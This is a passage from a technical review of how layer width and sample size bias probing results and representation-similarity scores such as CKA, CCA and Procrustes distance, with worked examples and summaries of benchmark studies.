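Another option is to plot accuracy against the complexity of the probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, trained many probes on each representation and kept those for which no other probe was both simpler and more accurate. These form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarizes the representation in one number. They measured complexity in three main ways, and width affects each of them differently:

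- The rank of the probe's weight matrix is at most the number of classes K, if K is below the width. A rank limit of 10 therefore means the same number of directions at any width, but not the same number of parameters. With 45 tags, a rank-10 probe has 8,130 weights at width 768 and 82,370 at width 8,192. For a yes-or-no property, one direction is all a linear probe uses anyway, so the limit has no effect.
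- The nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, measures the size of the weights. Doubling all the activations halves the weights needed for the same predictions, so layers have to be on a common scale.
- Accuracy on training data with shuffled labels measures memorization directly. It rises with width, so the same kind of linear probe counts as more complex on a wide layer.

In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, simple probes surprisingly gave better part-of-speech accuracy with vectors that identify only the word than with BERT, at every nuclear norm. The task is probably the reason, because looking up each word in the training data already gives 83–87% accuracy in these languages. On full dependency parsing, which requires the structure of the whole sentence, the area under the curve in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. In Marathi, which had only about 3,000 words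 of training data, fastText still scored slightly higher (0.27 versus 0.25).

### Penalties and rank limits

Tuning the penalty on a probe's weights separately for each width gives every layer its best accuracy, but it makes selectivity harder to compare. If the wide layer needs a stronger penalty, that also makes memorization harder, and selectivity rises for a reason unrelated to the representation. The control probe should at least use the penalty chosen for the real probe. It is more informative to vary the penalty at each width and compare accuracy on the real task at equal control accuracy.

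The type of restriction matters as well. Hewitt and Liang found that a small hidden layer, weight decay or fewer training sentences could each raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not reliably do so.

Recent studies often restrict probes to a few directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that, on 400 examples, a single direction separated reasoning from factual recall as well as a full probe of width 1,024. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), limiting a simple probe to the first 64 principal components hardly changed its performance in any model or layer. *H-Probes* (2026) projects activations to five dimensions by default in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but in the 14-billion-parameter model, the probe kept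 improving as the number of principal components used as input increased to 50.

Choosing the number of components by explained variance can discard the information a probe needs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) probed for which of ten languages a word came from. Probes on the full activations were at least 96% accurate in every layer of every model. In the middle layers of BLOOM models with 1.1 billion parameters or more, probes on the components that explained 98% of the variance were about 9% accurate, which is chance, while probes on the discarded remainder were at least 99% accurate. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model, accuracy on the high-variance components never fell below 77%. Anyone using only these components would have wrongly concluded that larger BLOOM models stop encoding the language in their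 middle layers.

### Comparisons of language models in 2025 and 2026

Probe results often improve with model size. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), grammaticality probes succeeded on 13.4% of 67 datasets for Pythia-14m, the smallest of 25 models, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Size predicted the success rate better than any other factor. Larger models are usually wider too, so we cannot infer from this correlation how much of the improvement comes from width.

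*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) shows how much a control can change such a comparison. It tested whether seven models represent who performs an action. In "Mary promised John to leave", Mary is the one leaving, but in "Mary persuaded John to leave", it is John. For verbs like "promise", the best probes on the six smaller models relied largely on recognizing particular verbs, and their accuracy did not carry over to verbs left out of training. Only the 14-billion-parameter model passed this test, though all seven passed it for verbs like "persuade". Memorizing words therefore inflated the smaller models' results, although from width alone one would expect more memorization in the larger model.

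Control scores change less when width is fixed. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity through the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The control scores hardly changed, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was nearly the real score curve shifted by a constant. For two measures of sentence structure, selectivity was negative throughout but still rose steadily. The trend within one model was therefore informative even where the values made little sense.

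A control also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it when copied into another run. Activations from early positions helped more often, so the control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat it, by similar average margins in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

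Shuffling all the labels does not show whether a probe relies on a shortcut such as task format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes classified three types of reasoning with near-chance accuracy in early layers and perfect accuracy by layer 32. A test with 5,000 label shuffles gave p < 0.0002. But each type of reasoning had its own task format, which explained the entire separation.

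Subtracting a control also adds the control's error to the result. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compared probe accuracy across the layers of Pythia models to detect whether they had seen benchmark questions in training. After subtracting a baseline for differences between the sets of questions, one comparison had a p-value of 0.0075. Including the baseline's uncertainty raised it to 0.0745. Selectivity has the same problem, because control accuracy varies with the random assignment of labels to words. Repeating the control with several sets of random labels at each width would show how large a difference in selectivity has to be to exceed this variation.

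## Bringing representations to a common width, and using untrained networks as a baseline

Calibration adjusts a score after it is computed. Researchers can also give all representations the same number of columns before computing a score, or compare each network with an untrained one of the same width. Equal width is easy to achieve, but most scores depend more on effective dimension, which can still differ between representations of the same width.

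### Padding, sampling, projection and PCA

Zero-padding adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. This leaves every distance, inner product and eigenvalue unchanged, so the chance levels of CKA and CCA also stay the same. Padding only allows the use of formulas that require matrices of equal shape.

Sampling keeps a random subset of the neurons, so each column still stands for one neuron, but the effective dimension falls. If all neurons have the same variance, a sample of 384 neurons from a layer of 4,096 has an effective dimension of about 81 when the full layer has 100, and about 298 when it has 1,000. The result can also depend on which neurons are drawn. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 1,000 has variance 1,000 and the others are independent with variance 1. A sample of 100 neurons has a one in ten chance of including the high-variance neuron. Its effective dimension is 1.2 if it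 does and 100 if it doesn't. A researcher should therefore draw several samples and report how much the score varies.

Random projection multiplies the activations by a random matrix, so each new column mixes all the neurons and the large one always contributes. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says how many columns are enough. In a common version, some projection to m columns changes every squared distance among n inputs by at most a fraction ε, provided that

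m ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

The required number of columns, m, does not depend on the original width. With 1,024 inputs, m has to be 5,942 to guarantee an error of at most 10%, 1,600 for 20% and 333 for 50%. For a layer of width 4,096, the 10% guarantee therefore requires more columns than the layer originally had.

The lemma bounds the error for the worst of 523,776 pairs of inputs. For a typical pair, the relative error in the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2/m) for m columns, or about 7% when m = 384. This error changes more neighbor relations when the distances are more alike. In a Gaussian layer with an effective dimension of 32, squared distances have a relative spread of 25%, so the projection preserves many neighbor relations. With 4,096 equal variances, the spread is only 2.2%, and the nearest neighbors after projection depend largely on the random matrix.

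Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the activations onto their directions of greatest variance and keeps the first few. No other linear projection to the same number of columns keeps more variance, but the share it keeps depends on the layer. If the variances fall as 1/i, 384 components explain 90% of the variance at width 768 and 68% at width 8,192. If the variances are all equal, 384 components explain 50% and 5%.

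Keeping a fixed share of the variance, as SVCCA usually does, reduces the layers' widths but does not make them equal, because the number of components kept differs between layers. The table includes this method for comparison and shows what each method does to two layers whose variances fall as 1/i. For sampling, all neurons are assumed to have the same variance.

| Method | Columns, narrow layer | Effective dimension | Columns, wide layer | Effective dimension |
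|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 32 | 8,192 | 56 |
| Zero-padding | 8,192 | 32 | 8,192 | 56 |
| Sampling neurons | 384 | 31 | 384 | 49 |
| Random projection | 384 | 29 | 384 | 49 |
| PCA, 384 components | 384 | 26 | 384 | 26 |
| PCA, 90% of variance | 373 | 26 | 3,140 | 45 |

PCA to 384 components gives both layers the same effective dimension only because their variances decrease in the same way from one component to the next. The layer with one variance of 1,000 and 999 variances of 1 would have an effective dimension of 1.9 after the same reduction.

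PCA can reduce the width without changing the score. After centering, the representations of 1,024 inputs span at most 1,023 dimensions, so 1,023 components preserve all the distances between them exactly. For example, two unrelated Gaussian layers of width 8,192 with equal variances have a CKA of about 0.89 on these inputs both before and after the reduction.

### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

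The orthogonal Procrustes distance compares two centered representations, X and Y, each scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. The singular value decomposition of XᵀY gives the rotation that brings them closest together, and the sum of the singular values is their similarity after rotation. The squared distance is 2 minus twice this similarity.

Rotating one matrix onto another requires equal widths, but the sum of singular values can be computed without them and gives the same result as padding the narrower matrix with zeros. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) allows either padding or PCA, and the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a narrow layer has 64 directions of variance 1, and a wide layer has the same directions with variance 2, plus 192 unrelated directions of variance 1. With unlimited data, the similarity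 is 0.63 after padding. If PCA reduces the wide layer to 64 components, the similarity is 1 because PCA removes the unrelated directions.

Williams and colleagues define a family of distances that includes this one. A fixed transformation maps each representation into a space of p dimensions, and the distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation. The transformation can also whiten the data (equalize the variances), fully or in part. With full whitening, the similarity is the mean canonical correlation. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses full whitening to make layers of different shapes and types easier to compare, but the distance then fails in the same way as CCA once the widths reach n − 1.

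The main advantage of these distances is that they satisfy the triangle inequality. If model A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. One minus a similarity does not guarantee this. If the similarity is 0.87 between A and B, 0.87 between B and C, and 0.50 between A and C, then A and C are 0.50 apart, although the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.26. The angle whose cosine is the similarity does satisfy the inequality. In this example, it is about 30 degrees for each of the two closer pairs and 60 degrees for A and C.

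Whether a distance satisfies the triangle inequality matters when researchers sort many models into clusters. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain and found that one minus the similarity violated the inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs. In the first layer of a large collection of image networks, it did so for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs. Hierarchical clustering of the mouse data also produced a different tree when they used the angle instead of one minus the similarity.

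When models have different widths, the triangle inequality holds only if each model keeps the same p-dimensional version in every comparison. Reducing the wider model of each pair to the width of the narrower one can break it. Suppose model B has one direction, and models A and C have two each. A and C share B's direction as their strongest, but their second directions are unrelated. When reduced to one component, A and C are each at distance zero from B. But A and C have the same width, so they are compared without reduction, and the distance between them is positive.

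### Procrustes distance with few inputs

A distance can satisfy the triangle inequality and still be badly biased. In a wide layer, the rotation has many free parameters and can fit accidental correlations, so the similarity comes out too high. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, calculated the effect for two unrelated layers of width d with independent neurons of equal variance. When n is much larger than d, their result implies a similarity of about

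0.85 · √(d/n).

With 100 inputs per neuron, the Procrustes similarity has a chance level of 0.085, compared with about 0.01 for CKA. The Procrustes similarity adds up singular values and CKA adds up their squares, so many small accidental correlations raise the Procrustes score more. Keeping the chance level below 0.05 at width 4,096 takes about 1.2 million inputs for Procrustes and 78,000 for CKA. The chance level of this version of the Procrustes score grows with the square root of d/n, the ratio of width to number of inputs, whereas Gröger and colleagues expect the chance level of Procrustes to grow in proportion to d/n.

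Pospisil and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error in the squared distance per neuron, which scales roughly as d/√n. Together, the two results imply that doubling the width requires between two and four times as many inputs to keep the worst-case error constant.

They then compared two trained ResNet-50 image networks, using 100 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer of each. With few images, the ordinary estimate was up to three times the value from 432,064 images. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 random selections of neurons and 50 images at a time. The bias was somewhat smaller for selections with a higher effective dimension (a correlation of −0.31), whereas for unrelated layers one would expect it to be larger. This may be because the true similarity also varied between selections. The formula for unrelated layers is therefore not a reliable correction for trained ones.

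Their alternative estimator uses products of different inputs to estimate sums of powers of the squared singular values without bias, then combines these sums to approximate the sum of the singular values. The researcher sets the maximum bias, and lowering it makes the estimate noisier. On recordings of mouse visual cortex, with 40 neurons in each group, the confidence interval for the similarity ran from about 0.25 to 0.75 even with about 2,800 images. The noise increases with width, so collecting more inputs is probably the better solution for language models, where inputs are easy to obtain. Bias can't be removed completely, since Xiong and colleagues prove that the squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator.

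### Dividing by the largest possible value

Researchers commonly adjust a score of a single representation by dividing it by the maximum possible at that representation's width, d. Effective rank, for example, is the exponential of the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the variance in each direction, and it can be at most d. Researchers can divide effective rank by d or the entropy by log d, and both ratios are 1 when the variance is equal in all directions.

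The table gives these values at widths 768 and 8,192 for three kinds of layer.

| Variances | Effective rank | Effective rank / d | Entropy / log d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 768 → 8,192 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Falling as 1/i | 152 → 657 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| 50 equal, the rest zero | 50 → 50 | 0.07 → 0.006 | 0.59 → 0.43 |

In the second row, effective rank more than quadruples, its ratio to the width falls by more than half, and the entropy ratio hardly changes, so a researcher could report any of three trends for the same two layers. In the third row, both layers use the same 50 directions, and the ratio falls only because it is divided by a larger d. Dividing by d removes the effect of width only if the number of directions a layer uses grows in proportion to its width.

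IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues proposed in 2021 to measure how evenly a representation uses its dimensions, has the same property. In terms of the participation ratio, its formula simplifies to

(participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1).

IsoScore measures the share of dimensions in use, so it falls with width whenever the effective dimension grows more slowly than the width d. Rottach and colleagues found that, across 27 text-embedding models, IsoScore fell with width while effective rank rose. They conclude that wider embeddings are less evenly spread. The wider models do use a smaller share of their dimensions, but measured by effective rank, they use more dimensions in total.

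The sample size also limits these ratios. With 1,024 inputs, effective rank cannot exceed 1,023, so its ratio to a width of 8,192 is at most 0.125 even if all the true variances are equal. Rottach and colleagues found that effective rank began to settle only after about 10,000 texts, and some of their datasets were smaller than that.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Shuffling the inputs shows whether two networks are related at all, which is a weak test when both receive the same images. Photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, especially in early layers. The same photographs therefore tend to have similar activations in both networks, even if neither has learned anything.

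Two layers with independent random weights and no nonlinear function show the size of the effect. Each is a random projection of the pixels, so each roughly preserves their distances. If the inputs have an effective dimension of γ and both layers have width d, their CKA with unlimited data is approximately

d / (d + γ).

For γ = 100, the similarity is 0.79 at width 384 and 0.98 at width 4,096, so it rises with width even without training. Because the similarity is real, neither debiasing nor permutation calibration would remove it.

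Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, try to subtract the contribution of the inputs:

1. Compute the matrix K₀ of similarities between the raw inputs, such as the inner products of their pixels.
2. For each layer, find the multiple of K₀ that best fits the layer's Gram matrix, and subtract it.
3. Set any negative eigenvalues of the remainder to zero and rescale it, because CKA requires a matrix without negative eigenvalues.
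4. Compute CKA between the two adjusted matrices.

The adjusted score is still unaffected by rotations and uniform rescaling. In a demonstration on the first layer of ResNet-18, an image network, the raw CKA was 0.99 between two networks with randomized weights and 0.95 between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned copy. After the adjustment, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained pair now scored as more similar. The demonstration used only 20 images, and estimation bias from such a small sample may have contributed to the high raw scores.

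In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10. They also made 50 random networks from the ImageNet one, either by adding strong noise to its weights or by permuting the weights within each layer. All the networks had the same architecture and therefore the same widths. The table shows the share of trained pairs that scored above the 95% interval for random pairs.

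| Block of layers | CKA, noise | CKA, permuted | Adjusted CKA, noise | Adjusted CKA, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In blocks 6 to 8, neither score identified more than 2% of the pairs. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers may really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. Subtracting a multiple of K₀ may also be too simple for deep layers, which transform the inputs in more complicated ways. Subtracting the previous layer's similarity structure instead identified more pairs in deep blocks, but it removes whatever the two networks had in common up to that point.

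They also fine-tuned a language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text and compared each version with the original. Models fine-tuned on languages more different from English should have changed more. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the adjusted score. These figures come from ten training runs per language, but only four languages.

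Subtracting pixel similarity can remove structure that both networks learned to use, because photographs with similar pixels often show similar things. The adjustment also doesn't correct for width. The adjusted matrices still have positive diagonals, so their CKA has a chance level above zero that depends on effective dimension.

### Untrained networks of the same width

An untrained baseline measures the combined effect of the inputs, architecture and width on the similarity score without modeling any of them. For each trained network, the researcher creates several copies with new random weights, records their activations on the same inputs, and computes the same score after the same preprocessing. If similarity rises with width as much for untrained pairs as for trained pairs, the trend is not evidence that larger networks learn more similar representations. The same control is useful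 for probes, because they can decode many properties from wide random networks.

How a researcher randomizes the weights can determine the result. In block 3 of the test by Cui and colleagues, ordinary CKA identified every trained pair when the baseline had permuted weights and none when it had noisy ones. Permuting the trained weights preserves their distribution, while strong noise changes it. The best baseline for representing the network before training uses new weights drawn from its initialization distribution.

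Trained pairs can also score lower than untrained ones. Random layers may largely preserve the similarities between inputs, while training changes those similarities in partly different ways in each network. Subtracting the baseline would then give a negative number, even though the networks may have learned many of the same features. Plotting the trained and untrained scores separately against width, with the variation between random copies, is more informative.

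Trained and untrained networks of the same width can have different effective dimensions. In the experiments of Kutluozen and colleagues, some random vision networks had participation ratios below 4. Their chance level under CKA would be very low, and the highest score they could reach with a trained network might be very low too. A study that uses an untrained baseline should therefore report effective dimensions and shuffled scores for both kinds of network.

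The untrained baseline probably matters less for the image–text comparisons behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. An untrained vision model mostly preserves similarities between pixels, and an untrained language model mostly preserves similarities between strings of words. An image and its caption have little in common at that level, so untrained pairs should score close to chance. Two vision models receive the same pixels, so they may be similar even before training, and researchers can attribute a high score to training only after comparing it with the score of untrained copies.

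## Tests in which the right answer is known

Shuffled inputs and untrained networks show how high a score can rise without any shared learning. To test whether a score also detects real similarities and differences, researchers need representations whose relation they already know or can measure another way. Several groups have built such tests, but most compare networks of a single architecture, so width hardly varies.

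### Matching layers across random seeds

If two networks differ only in their random initial weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. Kornblith and colleagues measured how often this corresponding layer had the highest similarity score, using ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the encoders of ten translation models.

| Score | Convolutional networks | Translation models |
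|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Random guessing | 11% | 8% |

The first column gives a well-known reason to prefer CKA to CCA. But the mean CCA correlation did much worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic error, and width may be the cause. If every position counts as a feature, the layers of these convolutional networks shrink from 16,384 values per image to 64. With 50,000 training images, the mean squared correlation expected by chance for a layer of 4,096 values is 0.08 with its counterpart and 0.33 with the first layer. CCA can therefore favor a wide layer over the correct one.

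All layers in the translation models have the same width, so the chance level is the same for every candidate. Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations at four points in each layer of these models, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of them (the table shows one of them). The test is therefore better evidence that CCA is unreliable when the candidate layers differ in width than that it cannot recognize corresponding layers.

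The correct match always had the same width as the original layer. Kornblith and colleagues write that CKA also finds corresponding layers in networks of different widths, but they report accuracy only for identical architectures. Cui and colleagues ran a similar test on five ResNet-18 networks with their adjusted CKA, which subtracts the similarity of the raw images. The adjusted version still matched every layer correctly, so CKA's success doesn't depend only on both networks receiving the same images.

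### Changes that affect behavior

The layer-matching test assumes that differences between random seeds are unimportant. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) instead measures whether a change affects what a network or a probe can do. A good score should respond to changes that have such an effect and ignore the rest.

They first removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. A sentiment probe was 80% accurate before the removal.

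| Score | Components removed before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA was the least sensitive because it depends heavily on the largest components. PWCCA was too sensitive, and measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two separately trained BERT models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

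Ding and colleagues then built larger benchmarks. In each one, they measured the distance of every other representation from the one with the best accuracy. They report the rank correlation between these distances and the differences in accuracy. The table shows some of the results.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
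| Seed and components removed from BERT | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed of BERT | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seed and layer of ResNet-14 | House numbers (probe) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed of ResNet-14 | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

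Procrustes was never far behind the best score. Ding and colleagues attribute this to its weighting of directions, which lies between those of CCA and CKA.

The third row also complicates the layer-matching test. The fine-tuned models performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult ones ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. A score that separates networks with different seeds may therefore reflect a real difference.

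All layers within each BERT benchmark have the same width. Removing components reduces the number of directions from 768 to as few as one, but this produces a truncated copy of a wide layer rather than a layer from a narrow network. The layers of ResNet-14 differ in size, and some have more values than there were images, so Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for them.

### ReSi and later benchmarks

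The largest benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), tests 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate networks trained on different proportions of random labels, with different shortcuts in the data, or with different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether neighboring layers score as more similar than distant ones.

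No measure did best in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. The best measure for vision was the Jaccard similarity of neighbor lists, which divides the number of shared neighbors by the number that appear on either list. Even the best measures were often weak. For ResNet-18 on a set of 100 image classes, no measure's correlation with the difference in accuracy exceeded 0.36. These correlations are also imprecise, because each comes from the 45 pairs formed by ten networks.

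Preprocessing mattered too. Two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. For one graph network, the version with scaling had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in predictions, while the version without scaling had a correlation of −0.18.

The first five tests compare the last hidden layers of networks with the same architecture, so the widths are equal. ReSi includes ResNets of three sizes but never compares one size with another. Only the layer-order test can involve different widths. In the examples that Klabunde and colleagues report in detail, the correlation between PWCCA similarity and the closeness of layers was 1.00 on BERT but only 0.11 on ResNet-18, whose layers differ in width. For CKA, it was 0.96 on BERT and 0.87 on ResNet-18. This matches the pattern in the layer-matching test, although BERT and ResNet-18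 differ in much more than width.

*From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses ReSi and a second public benchmark to evaluate new measures that compare whole networks rather than single layers. It also describes performance as very task-dependent.

One recent test does compare networks of different widths. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, took the last layer before the output of 35 image networks and checked whether networks from the same family were more similar than networks from different families. They divided the gap between the two average similarities by the standard deviation within the groups:

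- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two networks' tables of pairwise distances, gave a separation of 3.95.
- Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons and lets a neuron be split among several partners if the widths differ, gave 3.59.
- Procrustes, with zeros added to the narrower representation, gave 3.03.
- Linear regression gave 2.02.

With 50,000 images and at most 4,096 values per image, estimation bias should be small. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the chance level of RSA stayed near zero at every width. But the families differ in width. The self-supervised convolutional networks are all versions of ResNet-50, with 2,048 values per image, while the supervised transformers have between 384 and 1,024. A score that only compared widths would therefore separate these two families perfectly. Wu and colleagues also point out that networks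 from different families may converge, in which case a good score should not separate them.

The right answer is known exactly when a researcher changes a network without changing its function. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled individual neurons in pretrained image networks and adjusted the surrounding weights so that the outputs stayed the same. None of the eight measures that returned a value scored the two versions as equivalent. CCA and PWCCA would have. Whether the eight measures failed depends on whether a similarity score should ignore rescaled directions, the question already discussed for CCA. Here too, the two networks being compared have the same width.

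### Do wider networks learn more similar representations?

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with layers from a quarter to seven times their normal width. PWCCA between networks of the same size rose with width. Chance cannot explain this trend because they sampled 128 filters from every network. If they used all 50,000 training images, the ratio of filters to images was 0.003 for every network. Without the sampling, the ratio would have risen to 0.07 for the widest last layer, which had 3,584 filters, and the score expected by chance would have risen from about 0.04 to about 0.23.

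The sampling probably weakened the trend, because it discards more of a wide layer than of a narrow one. But the wider networks were also more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. Their last layers may have become more alike because they separated the same ten classes more cleanly.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, without equalizing the number of neurons. As width increased, CKA approached 1, first in the early layers and then in the later ones. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 values per image, or 6.6 times the number of images. Its chance level would be 0.87 if all variances were equal, but below 0.01 if the ith largest variance were proportional to 1/i. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise was due to chance from the ratio of width to sample size alone.

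Networks were also generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. If larger chance levels were the whole explanation, we would expect them to be more similar to the widest network, because the chance level rises with the effective dimensions of both layers and the widest network would normally have the largest effective dimension. Similarly, if layers were only random projections of the images or random samples of neurons from one population (two explanations from earlier sections), a narrow layer would resemble a very wide one more than another narrow one. So narrow networks probably also differ from wide ones in a systematic way.

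Gröger and colleagues checked for the chance effect in pretrained networks by comparing models of different widths within two families of vision transformers, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 images. The threshold that permutation calibration subtracts from linear CKA rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88), which confirms that chance inflation grows with width in trained networks. They do not report whether the calibrated similarity rises with width. The larger models in these families are also often deeper, so width is not the only difference.

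Model stitching compares representations without using a similarity score. A researcher connects the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small layer and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs well, the two representations count as similar. Researchers usually train the connecting layer to maximize performance on the task, so it can succeed by passing on only each image's class, in a form the second network classifies correctly, even if the two networks arrange the images differently.

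*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) uses the tests of Ding and colleagues to compare this method with direct matching, which trains the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's activations. Width can distort the results of both methods because wider connecting layers have more parameters. A linear connecting layer has about 148,000 parameters between two layers of width 384 and 16.8 million between two of width 4,096. Like a wide probe, a wide connecting layer can fit its training inputs perfectly, so direct matching needs separate test inputs. Better stitching between wider networks is therefore weak evidence that they are more similar.

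A network's outputs are better evidence, because their number does not depend on the width of its layers. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths on the same tasks. They used the maximal update parameterization (μP), which scales the initial weights and learning rates so that networks of every width, even infinite width, keep learning features. As width increased, the networks' outputs for individual test inputs moved steadily closer to those of the widest network.

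Training became nearly consistent at a width of about 128 channels for one pass through five million small images, about 512 for four passes through ImageNet, and about 4,000 for a language model trained once on Wikipedia text. As networks got wider, the CKA between their internal features and those of the widest network rose toward 1. So did the agreement between their attention matrices, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. The size of an attention matrix depends on the length of the text, not the width of the network, so larger matrices cannot explain this agreement.

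Wider networks trained in this way do learn more similar representations. The theory behind μP suggests a reason. In the limit of infinite width, the neurons of a layer behave like independent draws from a distribution that doesn't depend on the initial weights. Wider layers then become more alike through the sampling effect described earlier for recorded neurons. Morcos and colleagues had already mentioned a similar possible explanation for their trend.

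Narrow and wide networks differ in more than sampling. When Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks, which removes most of the variation between seeds, the average still performed worse than a single wide network. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that narrow networks resemble each other more than they resemble the widest one.

The convergence also has limits. On ImageNet and on text, narrow networks followed the wide ones early in training and then fell behind, so longer training requires greater width for the same agreement. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, performance on the training images did not converge even at the largest widths, although performance on new images did. They found no such consistency under the neural tangent parameterization, another common scaling. All of these experiments compared networks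 with the same architecture and training data, so the results don't show that wide networks with different data or architectures become more alike.
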